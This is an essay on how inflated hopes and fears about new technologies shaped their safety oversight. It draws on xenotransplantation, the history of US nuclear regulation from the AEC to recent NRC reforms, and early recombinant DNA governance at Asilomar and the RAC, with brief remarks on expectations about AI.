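# How inflated expectations about new technologies shaped their safety oversight, and what this means for AI

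## How expectations about a technology affect its oversight

Supporters of a new technology may say that it will end a shortage or cure a disease, while opponents say that it will cause accidents or something worse. Governments often have to decide on safety rules before anyone can tell which of these claims are true. They did so for nuclear power, genetic engineering, genetic testing, nanotechnology, fusion and self-driving cars, and they are doing so now for artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the earlier claims turned out to be wrong because people hoped for too much, feared too much or expected too little.

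A regulator in this position can act on a forecast or wait for evidence, and either choice carries risks. In the 1990s Britain acted on a forecast about xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissues into people. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) quotes a government regulator who remembered that whole animal organs had seemed "just round the corner". The supervising committee therefore included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist or neurosurgeon. The organs did not arrive, and the committee lacked expertise in another possible use of animal tissue, implanting cells in the brain. Waiting for evidence would have avoided that mistake but might have led to a worse one, because a transplanted organ could pass an animal disease to the patient, and the first good evidence of that danger might have been an infected person.

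That committee was part of an oversight regime, meaning the laws, agencies, committees, reporting duties and research budgets that together govern a technology's safety. The term is deliberately broad because a government makes a choice about safety when it funds no research into a chemical's toxicity, just as it does when it bans the chemical.

An expectation is a public claim about what a technology will do, good or bad, that others act on before anyone can check it. Hype means expectations, hopeful or fearful, that run well ahead of the evidence available at the time. A reasonable forecast can fail, so a later failure does not by itself prove hype, and an unsupported guess was still hype even if it turned out to be right. Ordinary usage is looser. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine) points out that consultancies sell models of a "hype cycle" to help investors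 time their decisions, while academics use the word when they study how expectations affect innovation.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

The academic work on this subject belongs to the sociology of expectations, which studies how claims about the future attract money, allies and rules, and so change what happens. Its researchers examine who makes a claim, who believes it and what the believers then do, but they don't make forecasts themselves. The field's organisation, the Expectations Network, began in 2002, and its *About the network* describes early hype as often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal editorial introducing the subject, became one of the field's standard references.

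The central idea of this work is that expectations affect the present. Sociologists call a statement performative when making it changes the situation it describes. Pierre-Benoît Joly's essay *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* recalls the classic example, which the sociologist Robert Merton discussed in 1948, of a bank that collapses because enough people predict it will and withdraw their money. Claims about technology act more slowly, by influencing budgets. Brown (2003) argues in *Hope Against Hype* that innovators almost have to exaggerate, because a modest promise would not win enough allies or investors. If that is right, exaggeration alone is poor evidence that a technology will fail, since the people behind successful technologies will have exaggerated too.

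The best-known account of the mechanism comes from the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente, who argued in his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), that people convert promises into requirements. He and Arie Rip developed the point in a 1998 article on membrane technology, the use of thin selective barriers to separate substances. Engineers worked on membranes for purposes as different as desalting water and cleaning blood. As the promise of "membrane technology" gained acceptance, these scattered efforts became a named field, and people then had to work to make the field live up to that promise.

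In rough outline, this promise-requirement cycle begins when a researcher makes a vague claim, for example that membranes could one day do some industrial job more cheaply than existing equipment. At first the claim commits no one to anything. Once a ministry or a company accepts it and puts it on an agenda, someone has to deliver, and the claim has to become a list of specific functions, perhaps a flow rate and a working life. The list marks out what Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, call a protected space, which in practice is a funded research project. Results from the project support a further promise, and the cycle starts again. The gap between promise and achievement may shrink with each round, but Borup and Konrad add that it does not always do so.

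Promises about a technology also create obligations for people who didn't make them. In Brown's account, such promises assign roles to innovators, investors, consumers and regulators, and are fulfilled only if these groups play their roles. A regulator's role is presumably to have suitable rules ready when the product arrives. Joly describes a sequence that begins with several options, moves to a promise about one of them and then to requirements, and ends with a general sense that there is no alternative. Joly and Le Renard (2021), whose cases include genetics and nuclear energy, likewise treat promises as a way to make a technology look necessary. Once people see a technology as necessary, they have to justify hesitating over it, and by 2004 a US commerce official was calling any attempt to halt nanotechnology unethical.

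Promises also break down, often abruptly. Van Lente found that advocates keep up the hype, or even raise it, as the underlying problems become plainer, because each new doubt threatens the support they depend on. Eventually the effort becomes too great and expectations collapse. According to Brown, this happened to British xenotransplantation when the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as reports leaked out that negative findings had been concealed. Safety rules are easy to blame after such a collapse. Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation* that promoters of a failed technology tend to blame too little money, too much legislation or an unready society, while their own credibility goes unexamined.

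Van Lente and Rip set out to explain how research fields form, not how safety agencies behave. A safety agency has legal duties, answers to courts and legislatures, and may have strong reasons to disappoint a technology's promoters. The cycle therefore gives grounds to suspect, but does not show, that promises shape safety rules as well as research budgets.

### Arguing from old futures

People who work on a new technology usually remember earlier ones that disappointed, and that experience might correct the next round of promises. Brown and Michael studied how this works in practice by interviewing people from xenotransplantation research, surgery and policy, holding discussion groups with members of the public, and reading documents going back two decades or more.

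Brown and Michael's interviewees largely agreed about the past. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer had made it seem possible to disguise a pig's organ from the human immune system, and one leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996. People believed that hyperacute rejection, the body's immediate attack on a foreign organ, was the only serious barrier, but other immune barriers came after it. Brown and Michael call this kind of recollection "retrospecting prospects", meaning remembering what one used to expect.

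The agreement did not extend to stem cells, then the new hope of medicine. A kidney surgeon who admitted to having misjudged xenotransplantation did not expect the same level of obstacles with stem cells because, the surgeon said, they do not go against basic biology as putting a pig's kidney into a person does. A biotechnology researcher at the institute near Edinburgh known for its work on cloning drew the opposite lesson, expecting stem cells to hit the "same brick walls" in both efficacy and safety, and attributed the optimism to people in need of money. Brown and Michael call this use of an old expectation in a present argument "prospecting retrospects".

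Brown and Michael argue that both statements help to bring about the future they describe. The researcher's warning makes it harder for stem-cell scientists to find allies, while the surgeon's distinction makes it easier. They therefore avoid simply siding with the researcher, who might seem to be the one who had learned something. They also find circular reasoning in the standard story of early optimism followed by obstruction. People infer that a technology is young from the high hopes around it, and then explain the high hopes by its youth, so nobody can use the story to work out how far the technology has actually developed.

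The study is based on fieldwork described as a small snapshot, so it cannot show how common each reaction is. It does suggest that when someone calls a technology the next nuclear power, or the next failed miracle, a regulator should ask which features the two cases share, because the speaker has chosen the precedent. The surgeon offered an answer to that question, though readers may not find it convincing.

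### Whom a regulator should ask

The disagreement between the surgeon and the researcher fits a broader pattern that MacKenzie (1998) proposed in *The Certainty Trough*. In this pattern, uncertainty about a technology is high among the people who do the experiments and have watched them go wrong. It is lower among committed users, who rely on the results but did not produce them. It is high again among outsiders, who may back a rival technology or object on moral, economic or political grounds. The certainty trough is the dip in uncertainty among committed users. MacKenzie called it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology trust it most and strangers fear it.

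Officials tend to be in the trough, among the people most certain about a technology, because they read summaries and meet the heads of programmes but seldom see a failed experiment. The regulator who had thought animal organs would soon be available was in that position. Brown and Michael also found that the trough had narrowed over time, with fewer people remaining certain about xenotransplantation as its difficulties became plain. This timing is a problem for regulators because doubts spread most widely after the early decisions, such as whom to appoint.

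Officials can ask researchers what to expect from a technology, but the answers may depend on the setting. According to Brown and Michael, a scientist who is raising money sounds certain, while the same scientist may sound doubtful in the laboratory. They attribute this to one person holding two roles, with the entrepreneur in effect a user of the researcher's findings. An official who hears scientists only at funding launches and public hearings will therefore hear their confidence but not their doubts.

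The other correction comes from a 2005 study by Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they work with. Lahsen found it hard to sort these people into producers and users of knowledge, since work on a climate model goes on at many sites. A more serious problem for the advice is that the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. People who work closely on a technology know about its recent failures, but they can also become attached to what they have built.

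Surveys about AI do not settle whether the certainty trough applies to it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that experts rated most projections about AI as more likely than the public did, though experts also differed more among themselves and rated some projections as much less likely. In Sweden, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that respondents with more knowledge of AI expected advanced capabilities later, although those who reported more knowledge were also less likely to belong to the sceptical group. Neither comparison separates people who build AI systems from those who buy or invest in them, the distinction the certainty trough depends on. Earlier research cited in *Perception Gaps* found expert forecasts only slightly more accurate than lay ones.

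So a regulator probably can't simply adopt any one group's confidence in a technology. It would do better to ask builders, users and rivals what has failed, what would have to work next, and what result would change their minds. Unlike general optimism, these answers are specific enough to check.

### Early choices and inflated fears

Even a well-advised regulator has to decide when to act. This is difficult because a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects, and it becomes harder to steer as they learn more. The problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

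Joly draws on the economist Brian Arthur to explain the second half of the dilemma. As people adopt a technology, other products grow up around it, larger production makes it cheaper, its users learn to get more out of it, and each new user may make it more valuable to the rest. Alternatives that nobody supported early on fall further behind until they are no longer viable. In agricultural research, for example, heavy investment in transgenic plants shut out ecological methods of farming that might also have had large benefits. Waiting too long lets this happen by default, but choosing early may fix the wrong path in place, and Joly sees no ready-made rule for when to choose.

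Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that are easy to correct. The promise-requirement cycle makes correction harder, because every round adds people who stand to lose from it. Expectations also have the most influence while a technology is still easy to steer, because there is little evidence then and people can mistake confident claims for knowledge.

A confident claim about a technology may be a fear. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims and turns them into fears. Suppose a company says that its test will reveal a customer's whole medical future, and a critic replies that insurers will exploit this knowledge. Both have assumed that the test works. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to warnings that AI might destroy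 humanity. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary from the National Education Policy Center, Vinsel also argued in 2024 that critical scholars too often study the latest hyped technology and neglect technologies that are already hurting people.

The idea of criti-hype is useful for identifying where a fear came from, but a fear that came from a sales pitch can still be correct. Someone who wanted to avoid regulation could misuse the idea to dismiss every serious warning as free advertising. The definition of hype given earlier offers some protection against this because it applies the same test to critics and promoters, based on the evidence they had at the time.

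Hope and fear about a technology seem to rise together. Brown argues that they inflate each other, since a technology with enormous power to help presumably has enormous power to harm. Joly similarly suggests that the wider the claims for an innovation, the stronger the counter-claims. Both proposals come from case studies and may not hold for every technology. Borup and Konrad thought that positive expectations outnumbered negative ones in most fields of science and technology, and that some fields had hardly any negative ones.

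### Four routes from expectation to oversight

Expectations about a technology can affect at least four aspects of its oversight: what a government regulates, who regulates it, when the rules arrive, and how much anyone spends on safety research. British biotechnology around the turn of the century is a first example of how each effect might work.

What a government regulates depends partly on what people think could go wrong and partly on how much harm they will accept for a benefit. Brown notes that most regulatory frameworks weigh costs against benefits, openly or tacitly. In a simple version, a committee allows an experiment if its immediate harm is smaller than the eventual benefit multiplied by the chance of achieving it. If the benefit is worth 100 units and the committee puts the chance of success at 5 per cent, it can accept any harm below 5 units. If enthusiasts persuade it that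 the chance is 50 per cent, the limit rises to 50 units, though the experiment is the same. Something like this seems to have happened with xenotransplantation, where the experiments on primates were among the most severe that British law permitted. A member of the regulatory body later told Brown and Michael that people often underplayed the harm to the animals, and that the potential benefits "are grossly overestimated". Exaggerated fear would bias the decision the other way and could stop experiments worth doing.

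The same influence can affect the choice of regulator, as the neurologists missing from a single committee show. A whole government may also come to share the promoters' interests, and one that has encouraged its citizens to invest in a company is badly placed to judge that company's claims. When Iceland opened its population's genetic records to the company deCODE, its government pressed for Icelanders to have the chance to buy shares. Many invested large sums, and the shares later fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

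The timing of oversight is harder to predict, because the same expectation can hasten or delay it. If people believe that a product is a year from clinical use, they have a reason to write rules at once. They also have a reason to put rules off, since promoters often say that the country is in a race and that latecomers will get nothing. We can't tell which happened just from knowing that expectations were high. We also have to look at who argued in each case that the matter was urgent and what they wanted done.

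Expectations also affect oversight through funding for safety research, which may be the least noticed route. Promises attract money for the technology itself, but nothing in the promise-requirement cycle guarantees money for studying its harms. In 2003 the British government offered £10 million to revive gene therapy research and suggested that clinical licences might follow within five to ten years. Trials had stopped only about six months earlier, after two patients in a French study developed leukaemia. Fear can also attract money for safety research. But if Vinsel is right about what attracts researchers, some of that money will go to the most dramatic danger, leaving less for duller hazards that people already face.

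Safety rules can also come about for reasons other than expectations. An accident may force a government to act, a new minister may want a reform, or scientists may find good evidence of harm. Expectations are the more likely cause where oversight changed along with public claims about the technology while the evidence of danger stayed much the same. They probably explain less where an accident or laboratory result came first.

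The same comparison works for expectations that were too low, which are easier to overlook because they leave no broken promises. Brown thought that people overestimate technologies in the short term and get them wrong altogether in the longer term, so that some come as a complete surprise. Xenotransplantation later became an example. By 2003 its own researchers were describing it as a fading field, and the one at the Edinburgh institute said only "who knows" about a second phase. In January 2022 surgeons in Baltimore transplanted a heart from a genetically modified pig into a man, who lived for about two months. A government that had kept up its oversight only for technologies people still believed in would have been unprepared for the operation.

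## Nuclear power: one agency to promote it and to regulate it

Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, Americans read that atomic energy might one day run cars, heat individual homes and power tiny generators wired into clothing. At first the government kept the technology to itself. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency led by five commissioners, to manage it, mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and gave the AEC three jobs: to continue making weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. The last two formed a dual mandate, one agency's legal duty both to promote a technology and to regulate its safety.

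Energy forecasts gave no reason to hurry. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the urgency mostly to fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, and to a wish to show that nuclear technology could do some good. In 1953 one AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". Yet *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) concludes that none of the AEC's main reactor projects at the time promised significant civilian power within the decade. Congress had accepted the promise of civilian nuclear power and made it a national goal, which the AEC now had to meet.

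### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known promise about nuclear power came from Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, who told science writers in a 1954 speech that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. In the same passage, he predicted much longer lives and an end to great famines.

Strauss did not say what would produce the electricity, but he most likely meant fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which powers every commercial reactor. Some defenders of the industry have argued that he meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, on which the AEC had a secret programme. Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors today, reports in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. The speech dealt with fission throughout. A few days later, radio reporters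 asked Strauss about "commercial power from atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

But Strauss was speaking for himself. He told the audience that a serious government body should not make predictions, though "as a person, I suffer from no such inhibition". The power industry disliked his prediction. The president of one utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, and a trade magazine called it a delusion.

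The speech is therefore poor evidence that the United States regulated reactors lightly because it expected almost free electricity. Power companies expected nuclear power to cost more than coal power, and many hesitated to invest, so the AEC had to make the business attractive.

### Permission to build first

One way the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power was by keeping the rules light. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1955 that the technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC's staff judged each reactor separately because engineers still knew too little to write general standards. A company could start building once the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and had to settle the remaining safety questions before loading fuel. This made sense for an immature technology, but a company could have spent most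 of its money before those questions were settled.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a design meant to produce more fuel than it used, and engineers had much less experience with it than with water-cooled reactors. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it did not have enough information to say that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the application was still pending, Strauss told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

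The commissioners voted three to one in August to grant the permit. Their staff was more hopeful than the committee because the company had agreed to run tests. Even so, Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before being satisfied about safety, and argued that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC also refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan.

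Walker and Wellock do not think the AEC was careless. Its radiation limits followed the best expert advice, and it never claimed that accidents were impossible. But the agency found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors.

### The worst accident and who would pay for it

Reactor builders also wanted insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but a bad accident could cost far more than that. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped.

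To inform the debate, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the AEC, asked how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a 1957 study known as WASH-740, which assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. It estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the AEC polled experts on the odds and put them at around one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. Since the odds were only a guess, opponents of nuclear power naturally quoted the calculated consequences. Time magazine later judged that these figures had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument.

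Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. It added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million available from private insurers, and in effect capped compensation at $560 million unless Congress voted more. Senator Clinton Anderson had picked the $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid writing the industry a blank cheque. The $560 million was 8 per cent of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case.

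The Act was mainly meant to promote nuclear power, but it also included the safety reforms that followed the Fermi dispute. Anderson added clauses that gave the advisory committee a basis in law, made its reports on licences public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. Anderson's staff had also considered splitting the AEC in two, but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work.

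In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update of WASH-740, expecting better results. The results were worse because reactors had become larger, with perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case. The AEC then tried to show that such an accident was very unlikely. One contractor had little operating data and could conclude only that a major accident should happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. A second estimate was so optimistic that, even on its most pessimistic figure, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The regulatory staff thought both estimates useless. The AEC did not release the update until 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

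### Bigger reactors and an untested safeguard

Nuclear power began to look cheap in 1963, when General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money and hoped to attract other customers. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told President Johnson that the contract was an "economic breakthrough", though a price set below cost is weak evidence of what a technology costs. Westinghouse made similar offers, and together the two firms lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity they bought. Worries about air pollution from coal also increased demand.

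Manufacturers also went from designing 500-megawatt reactors to designing 1,000-megawatt ones, although their operating experience stopped at about 200 megawatts. Engineers called this practice "design by extrapolation". Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. Utilities complained bitterly about the resulting delays.

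Larger reactors brought a new danger. In 1966 experts reviewing two large plants realised that a melted core might burn through its steel vessel and then break the containment building, which they had counted on to hold in any accident. The AEC decided to rely on preventing meltdowns instead. That made the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks, the most important safeguard in the plant, but nobody had tested one properly. The AEC had planned a test reactor for this purpose since the early 1960s, but the project suffered from weak management and design changes. The AEC also had high hopes for a future reactor, the fast breeder, which Seaborg called "a priority national goal", and it moved some of the project's money there from safety research on the reactors that utilities were buying.

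Researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971. They heated a model core nine inches long (a real one was 144 inches), let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure held back the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict that emergency cooling systems would work, but they did not show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a power reactor in many ways.

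The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, and in June 1971 it issued interim cooling requirements that forced some plants to run at lower power. When the news came out, the AEC agreed to public hearings, which began in early 1972, took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. AEC experts disagreed publicly, and opponents accused the agency of silencing a dissenting staff member. The final rule changed the interim requirements in small but important ways. The AEC might have kept more trust if it had admitted the uncertainty at the start, but as a promoter of nuclear power it had good reasons not to, because reactor orders and money for the breeder were at stake.

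### The split and Three Mile Island

By then the AEC's leaders had begun to give up their role as promoters of nuclear power. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the industry that year not to expect the AEC to fight its battles, and described the agency as a "referee serving the public interest". Critics wanted to go further and break up the agency.

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and presumably license them faster. Critics who wanted promotion and regulation separated would not have liked that reason, but it was part of why the split happened. Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in 1974. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over development (NRC, 2025).

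The AEC also left behind a large study of accident risk, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. AEC leaders had wanted the study to "bury" WASH-740. Rasmussen's team found that accidents would usually do limited harm, but its 1974 draft put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, roughly 60 times the old guess. The team traced much of the risk to small leaks and human error, whereas regulators had concentrated on large broken pipes. Critics attacked the study's calculations and its comparisons with everyday risks, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

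Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and turned it down, and about half the core melted. The containment held. The reactor contained 66 million curies of radioactive iodine, of which less than 20 curies escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no rise in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. The NRC tightened its rules on operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant and required evacuation plans for the surrounding ten miles. It also set up an office to study operating data, after discovering that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants and nobody had put the information together.

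### Why did reactors become so expensive?

Walker and Wellock compare two New England plants. Yankee Rowe, licensed in 1960, cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, or about $220 per kilowatt. Seabrook, licensed in 1990, cost over $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, or about $5,200 per kilowatt. Consumer prices rose a little more than fourfold in those 30 years, so the cost per kilowatt rose roughly fivefold after inflation. Yankee Rowe's owners waited four years for an operating licence after first applying to build, and Seabrook's waited 17.

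One explanation is that the industry was paying to add safety measures it should have had from the beginning. The AEC had let companies build large reactors before it knew whether their emergency cooling worked, and changes to a half-built plant are expensive. Three Mile Island then showed that a serious accident could start with the kind of small failure that Rasmussen's team had warned about. Little radiation escaped, partly because of the backup systems that critics found excessive.

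Others think regulators overreacted. In 1969 two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory claimed that permitted radiation levels could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country were exposed to them. Most radiation experts thought the real risk was far smaller, and most plants already released less than 3 per cent of what the rules allowed. The AEC still proposed in 1971 to cut permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public. In 1997 the NRC required an extra spray system in a new Westinghouse design, although risk calculations indicated the plant was safe enough without it. In a 1994 report, the consultants Towers Perrin accused the NRC of "pricing nuclear power out of the competitive energy marketplace". An industry group had paid for the report, but Ivan Selin, the NRC's chairman at the time, also thought the agency had contributed to rising costs.

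Each explanation is probably right about different rules. The case that the rules were overdue is strong for emergency cooling and operator training, where tests or an accident had exposed a real weakness. The case that they were an overreaction is stronger for the radiation limits, which the AEC tightened in response to fear while the evidence of harm remained weak. But Selin was talking about the cost of running plants, not building them, and Seabrook's delays also came from lawsuits, demonstrations and a Massachusetts governor who refused to help plan an evacuation. The rules made after Three Mile Island also cannot have started the slump in orders, because American utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, the year before the accident. Two plants are too few to show how much each of these causes added to the cost.

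### Promotion returns

Governments kept trying to speed up the NRC. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of these efforts, including the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The most forceful was Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. It directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. The NRC had nine months to propose rules and 18 to finalize them (American Nuclear Society, *The transformation of the NRC*). That June, Trump also dismissed Chris Hanson, the first sitting NRC commissioner to be removed by a president.

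The NRC published a series of proposals in 2026, including separate licensing rules for very small reactors in May and a 553-page licensing overhaul by early July. It finalised its first major change to the reactor rules under the order in October, a month before the 18-month deadline. The change lets companies seeking a commercial licence rely on approvals and test results from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has tested. The NRC explains in the rule that, under the order, reviews of such designs should consider only new risks and not reopen questions those departments have settled. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one.

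The NRC is still legally separate from the agencies that develop reactors, so the old dual mandate has not returned. But the separation is weaker in practice if the NRC has orders to encourage the industry and accepts safety findings from a department that promotes it. How much weaker will depend on how hard the NRC questions those findings, especially when a company wants to build a much larger reactor than the one it tested.

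In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose warning the AEC had overridden in the Fermi case. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support of the change. The committee will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies and other matters important to safety. It would still examine a reactor as unusual as Fermi, but it might not have examined the plants under review in 1966, because they were larger versions of a familiar design. The experts discovered the danger to the containment only while reviewing those plants.

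## Genetic engineering: one committee through two swings, 1974 to 2019

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for much of the medical research in American universities. It set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) on 7 October 1974 to advise it on the safety of genetic engineering, according to NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*. The RAC dealt first with biologists' fear that they might create new diseases, and later with doctors' hope that the same techniques would cure existing ones. The NIH's position was similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's because it paid for much of the research that it now had to restrain, although no law gave it a dual mandate.

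Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the usual method. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, and cuts up the DNA of another organism, such as a fly, a frog or a person, in the same way. When the researcher mixes the two, some of the loops close again with a piece of foreign DNA inside. The researcher puts these loops back into bacteria, which copy the foreign piece each time they divide. The foreign piece usually adds less than one part in a thousand to a bacterium's DNA, but in the early 1970s nobody knew whether one extra gene could make a harmless bacterium dangerous.

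### The scientists ask for a pause

Biologists began to worry about recombinant DNA before anyone had reported making it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the combination into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the experiment. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, describes these events in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

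Two years later the technique became much easier. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and his colleagues had used an enzyme to splice two plasmids together. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

Berg's committee published its answer in July 1974, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The committee also asked the NIH for an advisory panel, which became the RAC, and called for an international conference.

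In 1974, nobody had evidence that recombinant DNA had harmed anyone. Berg's committee argued that the hazards were unknown and that scientists should assess them before going further, which was a reasonable description of the evidence. It did not predict an epidemic. The hype came later, from people who were certain the technology would lead to disaster or work miracles.

### Asilomar

About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers wanted to discuss hazards and had asked speakers to play down the benefits. Many attendees were more interested in the experiments than in the hazards. Alexander Capron, one of the few lawyers there, recalled in Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that scientists queued for a payphone to tell colleagues at home about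 the latest advances.

The meeting included leading molecular biologists but few experts on infection. One exception was Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics. He and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. When the panel on plasmids proposed elaborate restrictions, Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had helped start the moratorium, now wanted to end it.

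Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for biological containment, which meant doing the experiments in bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. This approach did not depend on knowing the risk, because people who disagreed about how dangerous an escaped organism would be could still agree to make escape less likely.

On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and suggested that even the secretary of labor might gain authority over their work. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and by noon the next day the conference had accepted it, with only four or five people voting against. The statement allowed most work to resume under safeguards, ruled out some experiments for the time being, and said that precautions should be stricter at the start and change as scientists learned more. The RAC met for the first time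 the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The participants said very little about money. Cobb reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that a few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces both the fears and the commercial hopes to an experiment by John Morrow at Stanford, which suggested that dangerous genes might cross between species and also encouraged entrepreneurs.

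### Rules for an unmeasured danger

The RAC took most of 1975 to turn the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines. In December its chairman telephoned Fredrickson to report success, and came back looking crushed because Fredrickson wanted a public hearing. After the hearing, the NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines banned some experiments and set containment levels for the rest according to their supposed danger. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and P3 kept air flowing into the whole laboratory so that germs would not drift out. At P4, researchers worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Biological containment had three levels, starting with ordinary K-12 at EK1. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to weaken the bacteria further, for example by making them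 need nutrients that are scarce in nature or by making them sensitive to sunlight and bile. They also had to show the RAC, with data, that the bacteria would probably die if they escaped.

These levels were less precise than they looked, because the RAC had ranked the dangers by voting on them. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, concedes that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have brought in people from other disciplines, especially experts on infection. The British xenotransplantation committee had a similar gap because it lacked a neurologist, but the experts missing from the RAC would probably have argued for looser rules.

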